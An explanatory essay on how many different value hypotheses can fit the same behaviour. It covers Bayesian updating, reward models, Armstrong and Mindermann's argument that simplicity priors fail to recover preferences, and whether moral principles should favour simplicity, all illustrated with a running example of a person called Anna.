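# Structural assumptions about human values when the evidence fits many hypotheses

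## Why the same behaviour fits many different values

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person or group values from evidence, usually what they choose, rate or say. Economists do a version of it when they infer preferences from purchases, and AI researchers do it to build systems that act on what people want. But any such record fits several accounts of what the person values, and those accounts can have very different implications for situations outside the record. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the record has therefore also made an assumption about what form human values take.

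Suppose an observer knows only that Anna takes the bus to work although she could afford a taxi, mended her winter coat when she might have bought a new one, and borrowed a novel from the library although the shop next door had it in stock. She may value saving money, she may value limiting damage to the environment, or she may just like that bus, that coat and that library and be indifferent about everything else. Each of these is a value hypothesis, which is a complete candidate account of what somebody values, including in cases nobody has observed, and all three fit Anna's behaviour. Now Anna has to visit her sister, and she can fly for €40 or take the train for €120. If she values saving money, she will fly. If she values limiting environmental damage, she will take the train. If the third hypothesis is right, she will have no preference.

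Several value hypotheses can fit all the available data equally well, a problem usually called underdetermination. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe it with three terms in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A reward function represents what an agent values by giving a number to each state or action. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation. The planner is whatever process, rational or not, turns the reward function into the policy. An observer sees at most the agent's policy and has to guess the reward function and the planner.

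### What Bayes' rule does with a tie

Say the observer starts out giving the money hypothesis a probability of 0.5, the environment hypothesis 0.3 and the "just those things" hypothesis 0.2. These starting probabilities are the prior. People are a bit erratic, so let each hypothesis give a probability of 0.9 to each choice Anna actually made. Bayes' rule, in the form that compares two hypotheses, is:

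posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under one hypothesis ÷ probability of the data under the other)

The three choices together have a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 whether Anna is saving money or protecting the environment. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 5 to 3. Another hundred such choices would multiply both sides by the same number and still leave the odds at 5 to 3. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the core of rational updating is that someone twice as confident in one possibility as in another should stay twice as confident after evidence that fits both.

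This matters when someone has to act. If the money-saver would fly with probability 0.9, the environmentalist with 0.1 and the third Anna with 0.5, the observer expects her to fly with probability 0.58. A second observer, who began with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the three hypotheses, gets 0.34. Even if the two watched Anna's commute together for twenty years, they would still choose different tickets to buy her as a present.

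Data is still useful. A fourth hypothesis, that Anna chooses at random, gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and after twenty choices the odds against it have grown by a factor of about 127,000. If the first observer also sees Anna take the train on the trip itself, the probability of the money hypothesis drops from 0.5 to about 0.12, while that of the environment hypothesis rises to 0.64. The problem arises only when hypotheses predict the observed choices equally well, but such ties are very common.

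Statisticians call the same problem partial identification. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains that the data determine a region of possible answers, and the prior alone determines how probable each answer in that region is. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, analyses a survey of HIV prevalence in which 36 of 787 test results were missing. The survey provides no information about what share of the missing results were positive, so a flat prior on that share stays flat however many more people are surveyed. An analyst can get an answer by assuming that whether a result is missing does not depend on what it would have been, but cannot test this assumption with the survey data.

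However, when Gustafson compared the models with and without that assumption, the data favoured the assumption by a factor of 3.73. The two models, with their priors, had predicted different numbers of missing results, and the survey did reveal that number. So whole families of hypotheses can become more or less probable even when particular members fit the evidence equally well. The shift depends on how the analyst spread the probability within each family, which is also chosen in advance.

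### Reward models

The most familiar value learner in AI is the reward model, a network trained to predict which of an AI system's outputs people prefer by scoring each one. Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Developers now combine this recipe with other kinds of training, such as on tasks whose answers a program can check.

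For the reward model itself, annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard link between scores and choices:

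P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero between two scores gives a probability of one half, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Training tunes the network to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 1,000 to every score changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can reveal the shift.

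### Where the ties come from

That added constant is a mild example of one source of underdetermination, changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same. Doubling every reward is another example, since Anna's best option stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such changes for the common kinds of data and proves which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinitely many observations. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns any number to each state, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the term added for arriving in a state cancels the term subtracted for leaving it. Only −Φ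 of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans does not change.

Often this is harmless. If the same action is best under all the tied reward functions, nobody needs to choose between them. It stops being harmless when circumstances change. Suppose Anna's bus breaks down one day in ten. She may value a smooth ride at 10 and a breakdown at −10, which averages 8, or she may value any ride at 8, breakdowns included. If a taxi is worth 5 to her after the fare, she takes the bus in either case. If the bus starts breaking down every other day, the averages become 0 and 8, so she switches to a taxi if she has the first set of values but not if she has the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a reward can depend on what happens next, and the data leave this kind of ambiguity, the learnt reward is essentially unconstrained wherever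 the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

The observer also does not know how well Anna's choices serve her values. Suppose that for a year she has ignored a letter from her bank offering better interest on her savings. Among people who value money, a careful saver might do this with probability 0.05, and someone who puts off paperwork with probability 0.9. An observer who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Anna is a procrastinator would calculate a probability of 0.135 that she would ignore the letter if she values money. An observer who puts that chance at six in ten would calculate 0.56. If an environmentalist with no interest in money would ignore the letter half the time, the first observer should count the ignored letter heavily against the hypothesis that Anna values money, and the second should count it slightly in favour.

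Armstrong and Mindermann put this as a formula, in which the probability of a policy π given a reward function R is a sum over planners p:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

We cannot apply Bayes' rule without P(p), the probabilities of the planners. They also prove that, with no restriction on planners, every reward function is compatible with every policy. They regard this as worse than the ambiguity from rescaling, because watching the person in more environments may not remove it.

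An observer can pick a planner, for instance by assuming that people usually choose what is best for them. But the assumed model of how values produce behaviour may not match the true process, a problem called misspecification. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat misspecification as separate from ambiguity, and doubt that anyone will fully eliminate either, except possibly in very narrow domains. These problems would matter less if AI systems only had to imitate people. But a system that copied Anna would ignore the letter too, and the goal of the programme described in the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* is a system that pursues people's aims better than they can, which requires telling Anna's aims from her mistakes.

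Even an observer who knew exactly how Anna's mind turns values into actions would still have to work out what she values in situations she never encounters. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it, say by running away from one. He represents a person's values as a function V over outcomes. Behaviour can reveal V on at most some subset S of those outcomes, so a learner that matches V perfectly on S may still assign any value to the rest.

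Statistics about other people can fill some of the gap, as when Spotify recommends bands its listeners have never heard. De Font-Reaulx grants that this works for music but doubts that it works for highly personal situations, where the population offers no good precedent. New technologies and new kinds of catastrophe have no precedents at all. The problem also gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because a system that can bring about more outcomes needs to be right about more of them. De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem is soluble, because people hold many values as means to more basic ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that people can't be asked about everything, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons, and that choosing which few to ask about already requires a theory of how values are structured.

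Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately set up a case where the same behaviour fit several values. They trained one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The preferences fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. After fine-tuning, the first copy picked cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these leanings more weakly, so the chats also contributed. Because the documents spelled out the intended reason, the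 researchers had deliberately planted a prior. The results are good evidence that earlier training can decide between hypotheses that fit the behaviour equally well, but little evidence about which way a model leans when nobody has planted a prior.

### Structural assumptions and their defences

Choosing between value hypotheses that fit the behaviour equally well requires a further assumption. A structural assumption restricts or weights hypotheses by their form before anyone looks at the data, so in Bayesian terms it is part of the prior. Three structural assumptions are common. Simplicity gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions in some chosen language. Smoothness is the assumption that cases close together in a chosen description have similar value. Locality is the assumption that the value of one part of a situation does not depend on parts unconnected with it. These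 overlap with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are any assumptions about values or rationality that cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

One argument for a structural assumption is that it is true of people. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values do have a rational structure, and cites work in cognitive neuroscience in support. Evidence about people could refute such a claim, but that evidence would have to come from something other than the choices that the competing hypotheses explain equally well.

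A more modest defence of the structural assumption is that learning cannot start without it. In their worked example, Liu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which turns a problem too open to solve into an ordinary regression. This makes the assumption useful but gives little reason to believe it. In Gustafson's missing-data example, giving an untestable assumption half of the prior weight cut the typical error by 16 per cent across a mix of cases in which the assumption sometimes held, but raised the error by 12 per cent across cases in which it never held.

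People also adopt assumptions for ethical reasons. A designer might insist that a stranger's pain counts as much as a neighbour's, whatever the annotators' choices suggest. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that methods for eliciting preferences already embed ethical commitments, for example about individual consumption versus collective goods, and that people who use these methods should acknowledge this.

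Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, defends an independence assumption in a similar spirit, but more on grounds of rational decision-making than of ethics. If Anna learns that a headache pill has no effect, the value she puts on taking it should no longer depend on whether she has a headache. If it still does, she is a counterexample to the claim that people's values actually divide along causal lines, but on Vassend's view she ought to revise her preference.

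## Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually take the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. An observer could infer Anna's values the same way, using a prior that favours short descriptions. Such a simplicity prior works well in most of machine learning, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails for values, because some of the shortest explanations of a person's behaviour get her values completely wrong. They prove only part of this argument, and much depends on the unproven part.

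### What simplicity does for ordinary prediction

Suppose someone has found a lamp on for nine evenings in a row and wants to predict the tenth. If all 1,024 possible ten-evening records were equally probable at the start, the two that fit the observations, one ending in "on" and one in "off", are still equally probable, so the observer has learned nothing about the tenth evening. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general version. If every way of labelling a set of cases is equally probable, every learning method gets the same share of unseen cases wrong on average, which is half when there are two labels. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems.

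The solution is to assume that some records are more probable than others. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in some fixed programming language. A very short program can output a million ones, but a program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses has to contain them, so it is about a million bits long. The Solomonoff prior gives each record a probability by summing 2^(−length) over all the programs that output it, so each extra bit of description roughly halves the record's probability. If "on every evening" takes 8 fewer bits to describe than "on for nine evenings, then off", the odds that the lamp will be on are about 256 to 1. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learning method beats guessing under this prior, though they call that result "extremely weak".

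There is better evidence from practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compressed the labels of real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need. They also found that the language model GPT-3 gives exponentially more probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and that even untrained networks lean this way. They use a standard guarantee for a rule h that somebody has fitted to n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ:

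error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 100,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down does at most 6 percentage points worse on new cases than on those examples. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the limit is about 19 points.

All of this concerns prediction. We will find out on the tenth evening if a prediction about the lamp is wrong, but Anna's behaviour may never reveal that an account of her values is wrong.

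### Splitting a policy into values and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that their observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, which no real observer could. The observer has nothing left to predict and only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. They call any such pair compatible.

To see what goes wrong, suppose there are two states, in which a letter from Anna's bank is either new or overdue, and two actions, opening it and ignoring it. Anna ignores new letters and opens overdue ones. Most people would say that she wants the better interest rate and puts off paperwork. This explanation can be written as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives 1 for opening a letter and 0 for ignoring it, whether the letter is new or overdue. The planner picks the best action for an overdue letter but ignores a new one regardless of the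 reward.

The theorem that every reward function is compatible with every policy has a one-line proof: a planner can output the given policy whatever reward function it receives.

In Anna's case, if each of the four combinations of state and action is worth −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. There are four policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, and for any given reward function a quarter of them produce Anna's policy π. An observer who considers all planners equally probable therefore gets P(π | R) = 1/4 for every reward function R, and learns nothing about Anna's values from her policy. There is also no safe way to help her, because whatever a helper does, it is at least half as bad as the worst possible choice under some compatible reward function.

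So far this is the lamp again, and a simplicity prior ought to fix it.

### Short explanations that get Anna wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reveal what Anna values, because of three pairs of planner and reward function that are compatible with her behaviour, which they call degenerate. The first combines a reward function of zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which outputs Anna's policy regardless of the reward. On this account, Anna wants nothing. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Anna does and 0 to everything else, so she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. The third reverses both signs, so that the planner takes the action with the lowest reward and the reward function gives −1 to whatever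 Anna does. On this account, she always does what she least wants.

The same double reversal works on the reasonable pair. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function R the way p treats −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Under the reversed pair, Anna hates opening letters, ignores the new ones, and does the worst thing available when one is overdue.

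| Explanation | Open new | Ignore new | Open overdue | Ignore overdue | What a helper maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the interest, procrastinates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Open every letter |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Wants whatever she does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Open only overdue letters |
| Always does what she least wants | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Open only new letters |
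| Hates opening letters, with the planner reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Leave every letter |

Each row of the table produces exactly the same behaviour from Anna, and no two rows give a helper the same instructions.

### How short they are

The degenerate pairs are short because each can be built by adding a few instructions to the shortest compatible pair, whatever it may be. For a real person, that shortest pair might take a million bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the person's policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than the pair. The indifferent pair adds an instruction to ignore the input and output this policy, together with a reward of zero. The greedy pair adds a reward function that returns 1 if the policy would choose the action and 0 otherwise, and a planner that tries each action and keeps the best. Putting one minus sign in the greedy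 pair's planner and another in its reward function gives the third pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits. They prove that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. They also prove that a pair and its sign-reversed version are within c bits of each other, since reversing the signs again restores the original.

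However, two pairs within c bits of each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves the weight with each extra bit, a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one, and the conversions could easily add 20 bits. If the reasonable pair happened to be the shortest way of producing Anna's behaviour, it could be far more probable than the degenerate pairs, and Occam's razor would have worked. The reversed twin is harder to rule out, because two minus signs may add very little length and no observation of Anna would widen the gap. Which twin is shorter could depend on whether the language has a shorter word for "best" or for "worst".

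Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A penalty on running time might exclude the greedy pair, which runs the person's whole policy once for every available action, but not the indifferent planner, which runs it only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that a greedy planner can be nearly as fast if it has access to the reward function's code, since it can then detect that the reward function is built from the policy and run the policy directly. Penalising only the reward function's length doesn't help, because zero is about as short as a reward function can be, and penalising only the planner's length leaves the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally long excludes all three pairs, but still allows mixtures, such as explaining Anna's new letters by indifference and her overdue ones by greed.

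Engineers rarely use Kolmogorov complexity, since no program can compute it in general. They use regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated solutions during training. When Rohin Shah introduced Armstrong's earlier, less formal version of the argument, he noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to regularisation in general. He still took the proof as a sign that regularisation would fail too.

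### The step without a proof

Occam's razor chooses wrongly only if the reasonable pair is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and say their arguments are mostly qualitative. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and point out that anyone who could define this formally would probably have solved the whole problem.

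The first argument is that human irrationality is full of detail. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include the size of this effect, the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and similar details for hundreds of other biases. The second argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people asked about a classic puzzle of choice under risk disagreed about the rational answer, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. A particular pair therefore contains choices that the policy does not determine. The third argument is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without success.

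The first argument shows that the reasonable pair is long, but a person's policy is long too, and the conjecture holds only if the pair is longer than the shortest way of producing that policy. The third argument is weak for a similar reason, since people also took a very long time to find the laws of physics, which are short.

The second argument comes closest, and it can be made more precise. A reasonable pair determines what Anna does, and it also determines how far each of her actions falls short of the best one available. Call this second thing her bias function, b. A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity says that, apart from small terms,

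K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π*)

where π* is the shortest program for her policy and the last term is the length of the extra program needed to get b from it. The reasonable pair must be at least about this long. For the degenerate pairs the extra term is tiny, because their bias functions are trivial: Anna either never falls short or falls short by the same amount every time. For the reasonable pair, b is a long list of different numbers, one for almost every situation in her life.

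Whether the conjecture is true therefore depends on how easy it is to get those numbers from the shortest program for Anna's behaviour. If that program works by running a planner on a reward function, they are easy to get, and the conjecture is false. If it describes neurons and how they learn, with no separate part for what she wants, somebody still has to decide which parts count as wants and which as mistakes, and writing that decision down takes extra bits. The second case seems more likely for humans, so the conjecture is probably true, but this relies on an unproven guess about brains.

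Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can build degenerate pairs there too. For example, the initial conditions could be empty and the law could be a complete list of the events that happen. Nobody thinks this is a reason to distrust physics. But physicists can repeatedly set up new initial conditions and watch the same laws act on them, whereas nobody can give Anna a different set of values and watch how her planner handles them.

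### A simulated test

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a demonstrator's values and way of planning together. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. The algorithm trained a neural network to model how a demonstrator planned while adjusting its estimate of the rewards, until the two together reproduced the demonstrator's moves. The researchers assumed that each demonstrator planned the same way on every grid, and they applied a mild complexity penalty to the network.

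In one version, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. An agent that acted on the rewards this version inferred earned 86.4 per cent of the maximum possible on average, compared with 2.6 per cent for the version without this initial training. However, the version without it was better at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that had recovered the rewards.

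This doesn't test the conjecture, because the penalty was nothing like Kolmogorov complexity and the demonstrators were not people. The 2.6 per cent figure was also identical for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly reflected their behaviour. But the learner clearly got better at predicting the demonstrators while knowing almost nothing about what they wanted, and an assumption about rationality fixed this.

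### Choosing a language in which the right answer is short

Description length depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result is false in some languages. A language could use the single symbol 0 for the reasonable pair and require enormous programs for everything else. But someone would already have to know the reasonable pair to design that language.

A less contrived version measures simplicity in human concepts. "She wants the interest but keeps putting it off" is a very short description for anyone who already understands wanting and putting things off. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which seem easy to people but are very hard to program. If human concepts make the reasonable pair short, a simplicity prior written in those concepts might well find it. The prior would then succeed mainly because of the concepts, which someone would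 still have to get into the machine.

### How short an extra assumption can be

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions and looking for the smallest sufficient set. One possible objection is that if human values are very complicated, any assumption strong enough to identify them must be just as complicated.

In a poker example from the paper's appendix, two exactly opposite reward functions can explain the same action. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right. One version would estimate her chance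 of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half.

This suggests a general rule that searches the agent's code for one part that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If the agent always acts by running the second part on the first, the rule returns the first as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns zero. The rule might fit on a page even though the reward function it finds could fill a library. An assumption can therefore be much shorter than the values it picks out, because it only has to specify where to find them.

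The rule has limits even for software, since no program can carry out such a check on every possible piece of code. It also assumes that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" stands for what its name suggests. Applied to a human brain, it would return zero. A version for people would have to specify how brains represent what people want, and nobody has written one. There is no proof that it would have to be as long as a description of human values, or that it would be short.

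An assumption also has to exclude more than it may seem. Two bits are enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs by name, but that leaves the pair on which Anna wants whatever she does except on Tuesdays. Anna's own words don't remove the need for an assumption. If she says "I should have opened that letter weeks ago", saying it is one more thing she does, and the indifferent planner produces the sentence just as it produces everything else. Most people would take the sentence as proof that she procrastinates, but even to count it as evidence, the observer has to assume that people who express regret about a choice are usually reporting their values. This assumption is short and quite a good one, but "people want the opposite of what they say" is just as short, so brevity can't be the reason to prefer it.

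### How people manage it

People routinely work out what others want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people had little trouble seeing and allowing for each other's mistakes. This should be impossible if values couldn't be inferred from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn by observation. They are probably right about simplicity, but people's agreement is weaker evidence for these assumptions than it looks, because people who all inherited the same assumptions would agree whether or not the assumptions were true. People also don't agree completely, as the differences between Americans and Indians show. Armstrong and Mindermann use those differences to argue that a reasonable pair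 contains arbitrary choices, and the agreement to argue that people share assumptions. Both can be true if people share rough assumptions and differ over the details.

Engineers already rely on such shared assumptions, often without noticing. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait, roughly posts that people click on but don't really want to see. Its programmers label some examples, train a network on them, and correct what look like errors in the results. With each label, they use their own assumptions about people to judge whether a click expresses a preference or is a lapse. This usually works because the users' assumptions are much the same, but it fails where they differ, and the programmers may mistake the failure for a bug.

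Schwarzer and colleagues build a method on the labels. They accept that behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward function, so they train a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples whose rewards are already known. On Shah and colleagues' simulated demonstrators, it came close to the best possible score. On robotics tasks, it recovered rewards even from very bad demonstrations, as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. However, the new behaviour has to come from the same source as the training examples, and someone has to supply the rewards for those examples. That is easy when a researcher has set the robot's task. For Anna, someone would first have to say what she really wanted in a large number of cases, which is the judgement the method was supposed to replace.

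### Whether there is a true reward to find

Perhaps the theorem is less worrying than it looks, because people have no single reward function for an observer to get wrong. Armstrong's earlier version starts from a similar idea, that an agent has no values until someone makes strong assumptions about its rationality. His example is an agent that keeps pressing one button, switches to a second whenever an outsider presses a third, and switches back if the outsider presses it again. The agent may want the first button pressed, and the outsider has done something like coercive brain surgery. It may want the second pressed, and the outsider has freed it to do so. Or it may be fully rational, and the outsider has changed its tastes. All three explanations fit the agent's algorithm, which the observer knows in full.

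*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of systems that represent uncertainty about which utility function (here, much the same as a reward function) a person has. These systems still assume that the person has one. A probability distribution over reward functions, however wide, cannot express the possibility that none of them is right.

One could then treat talk of values as a convenient summary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. For example, the short description "Anna wants to save money and puts off paperwork" lets us predict much of what Anna does, even if some days she acts differently. On this view simplicity is useful again, since the best account is the one that predicts the most for its length.

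But settling for approximate predictions doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Any short pair that roughly predicts Anna produces a rough policy. An indifferent planner with a reward of zero can produce the same policy at nearly the same length, so the two accounts predict her equally well. *preferences as an instinctive stance* separates the intentional stance, which people take to predict someone, from the stance they take to find out what would satisfy that person. Only the second requires telling the two accounts apart. Denying that there is a true reward function changes the question from which account is correct to which one a helper should act on when deciding whether to open the letter.

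### Simplicity with a restricted planner

The degenerate pairs all depend on the observer being willing to consider any planner. One way to rule them out is to count something as an agent's goal only if it is much shorter to describe than any policy that achieves it equally well. "Win at chess" passes this test for a grandmaster, because the goal takes one line to describe and a policy that wins as often takes far more. "Do whatever this grandmaster does" fails, because the goal is as long as the policy. Wanting nothing fails because every policy achieves it equally well, including very short ones, and wanting to lose fails because the short policy of resigning on the first move achieves it perfectly. The test removes all three degenerate pairs and the reversed twin, but it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is an assumption about rationality as much as about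 simplicity.

Most working methods restrict the planner more directly. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists and machine-learning researchers who infer preferences from sequences of choices both assume that people maximise expected reward. Even then, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and a simplicity prior can help to choose among them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues that assumes the planner takes the best action except for occasional random slips, and puts a Solomonoff prior only on utility functions.

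Any mistake in the planner then causes a mistake in the inferred values. Anna ignores every new letter. This is too regular to be a random slip, so a method of this kind would lead us to conclude that she likes leaving letters unopened.

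## Whether human values are themselves simple

An observer who can't trust the simplest explanation of Anna's behaviour might still expect her values to be simple. Moral philosophers often expect something similar. They collect moral judgements about particular cases, look for a few principles that account for most of them, and sometimes reject the judgements that don't fit. Whether this makes sense depends on how often the judgements are mistaken, and on what a moral judgement can be mistaken about.

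### Principles as curves

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares finding principles that fit our moral judgements to drawing a curve through scattered points. The judgements are the points, the principles are the curve, and whatever the curve misses counts as error. A wiggly curve can pass through every point, including those a straight line would miss. Hanson chooses between curves using Bayes' rule, with a prior that usually favours simpler curves and an assumed pattern of errors. He treats the principles chosen this way as the best estimate of moral truth, and concludes that the more error we expect in our judgements, the simpler the principles we should accept.

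Suppose Anna judges 20 cases in which somebody broke a promise. The rule "breaking a promise is wrong" fits 17 of her judgements, but she excuses three people who broke promises to large companies. With three exceptions added, the rule fits all 20. Let each judgement have the same probability e of being mistaken, independently of the others. The two versions of the rule do equally well on the 17 cases. On each of the other three, the longer version gives Anna's judgement a probability of 1 − e, and the shorter one gives it only e. In bits, the exceptions therefore gain

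3 × log₂((1 − e) / e)

| Expected error rate | Total gain in fit from the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12.7 bits |
| 15% | 7.5 bits |
| 30% | 3.7 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, the exceptions are worth adding only if they take fewer bits to state than they gain in fit to the data. Identifying three exceptions among 20 cases by number takes about 10 bits, which is worth it at an error rate of 5 per cent but not at 15. The phrase "except promises to companies" might take only 5 bits, if it is one of 32 equally natural exceptions, which is worth it at 15 per cent but not at 30.

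We can't determine the error rate from the 20 judgements alone. If we fit the rate separately to each version of the rule, the best rate is 15 per cent for the short one and zero for the long one, and the gain from the exceptions rises to 12.2 bits. We need some other reason to expect errors, and Hanson looks for one in the origins of the judgements. He uses two signs of error that he thinks most philosophers accept: a judgement arose from a historical accident, or it secretly favours the person judging or that person's group. His example is the feeling that health care is special. He argues that our ancestors looked after sick allies partly to show loyalty, so the feeling has both signs. He would rely more on judgements from other areas of life and apply the principles that fit those to health care. He says this might lead to something as general as utilitarianism, but need not. The evolutionary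 story is his own, and he admits that no overall account is widely accepted, so the conclusion about health care is much less certain than the general argument.

The general argument has limits too. If a single prejudice against companies produced all three of Anna's excuses, they count as one mistake, and at 15 per cent the exceptions gain only 2.5 bits. Hanson allows for such correlated errors. But a shared prejudice can also make a false principle look simple. In a society where everyone favours their own group, "favour your own group" fits nearly every judgement and takes four words. The argument also relies on a prior that already favours simplicity. Without one, any gain above zero would justify the exceptions.

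### Overfitting in ethics

A model overfits when it follows the random quirks of its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that ethicists run this risk and do little about it. Moral laws, if there are any, make acts right or wrong, while a moral model only predicts which acts are. A moral model can therefore be useful without being true in every case, much as a biologist's model of a cell membrane can.

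Powers gives an example from Kant, who held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end. This principle makes no distinction between men and women, yet Kant, like people around him, accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Without claiming to know how Kant reasoned, Powers describes the result as a good principle with an extra part added to make it fit the prevailing judgement. The extra part makes bad predictions elsewhere, for example that unequal pay is acceptable. It also removes the conflict between principle and judgement that might have led Kant to notice that the judgement was wrong.

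Philosophers still routinely revise a principle when it gives the wrong answer in one case. Much of this work concerns variants of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Powers counts 25 such cases in the index of one book by Frances Kamm. Williamson (2023) points out in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that few philosophers of science still accept the crude picture in which nothing can verify a theory but one counterexample can refute it. That picture is no more reliable in ethics, because if 15 per cent of our judgements are mistaken, a true principle will conflict with at least one of 20 judgements 96 per cent of the time.

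So it is a little surprising that Powers allows simplicity only as a tiebreaker between otherwise equally good models. A more complex model may explain more, and nobody knows how to weigh that against its complexity. Scientists can test their models on data they have set aside, but Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to do this. Ethicists also can't check whether the bystander should have diverted the trolley, as a forecaster can check a forecast against the weather.

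Powers suggests that ethicists instead give priority to cases that call for the same kind of evaluation and can be generated by a simple rule, such as "you can harm one person to save many". This rule covers the bystander case and the footbridge case, in which you can stop the trolley by pushing a man in front of it. It may not cover Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor is also heading for the five and will stop only if the diverted trolley hits the one. A model that gives a strange answer to the Tractor Case may therefore not need fixing.

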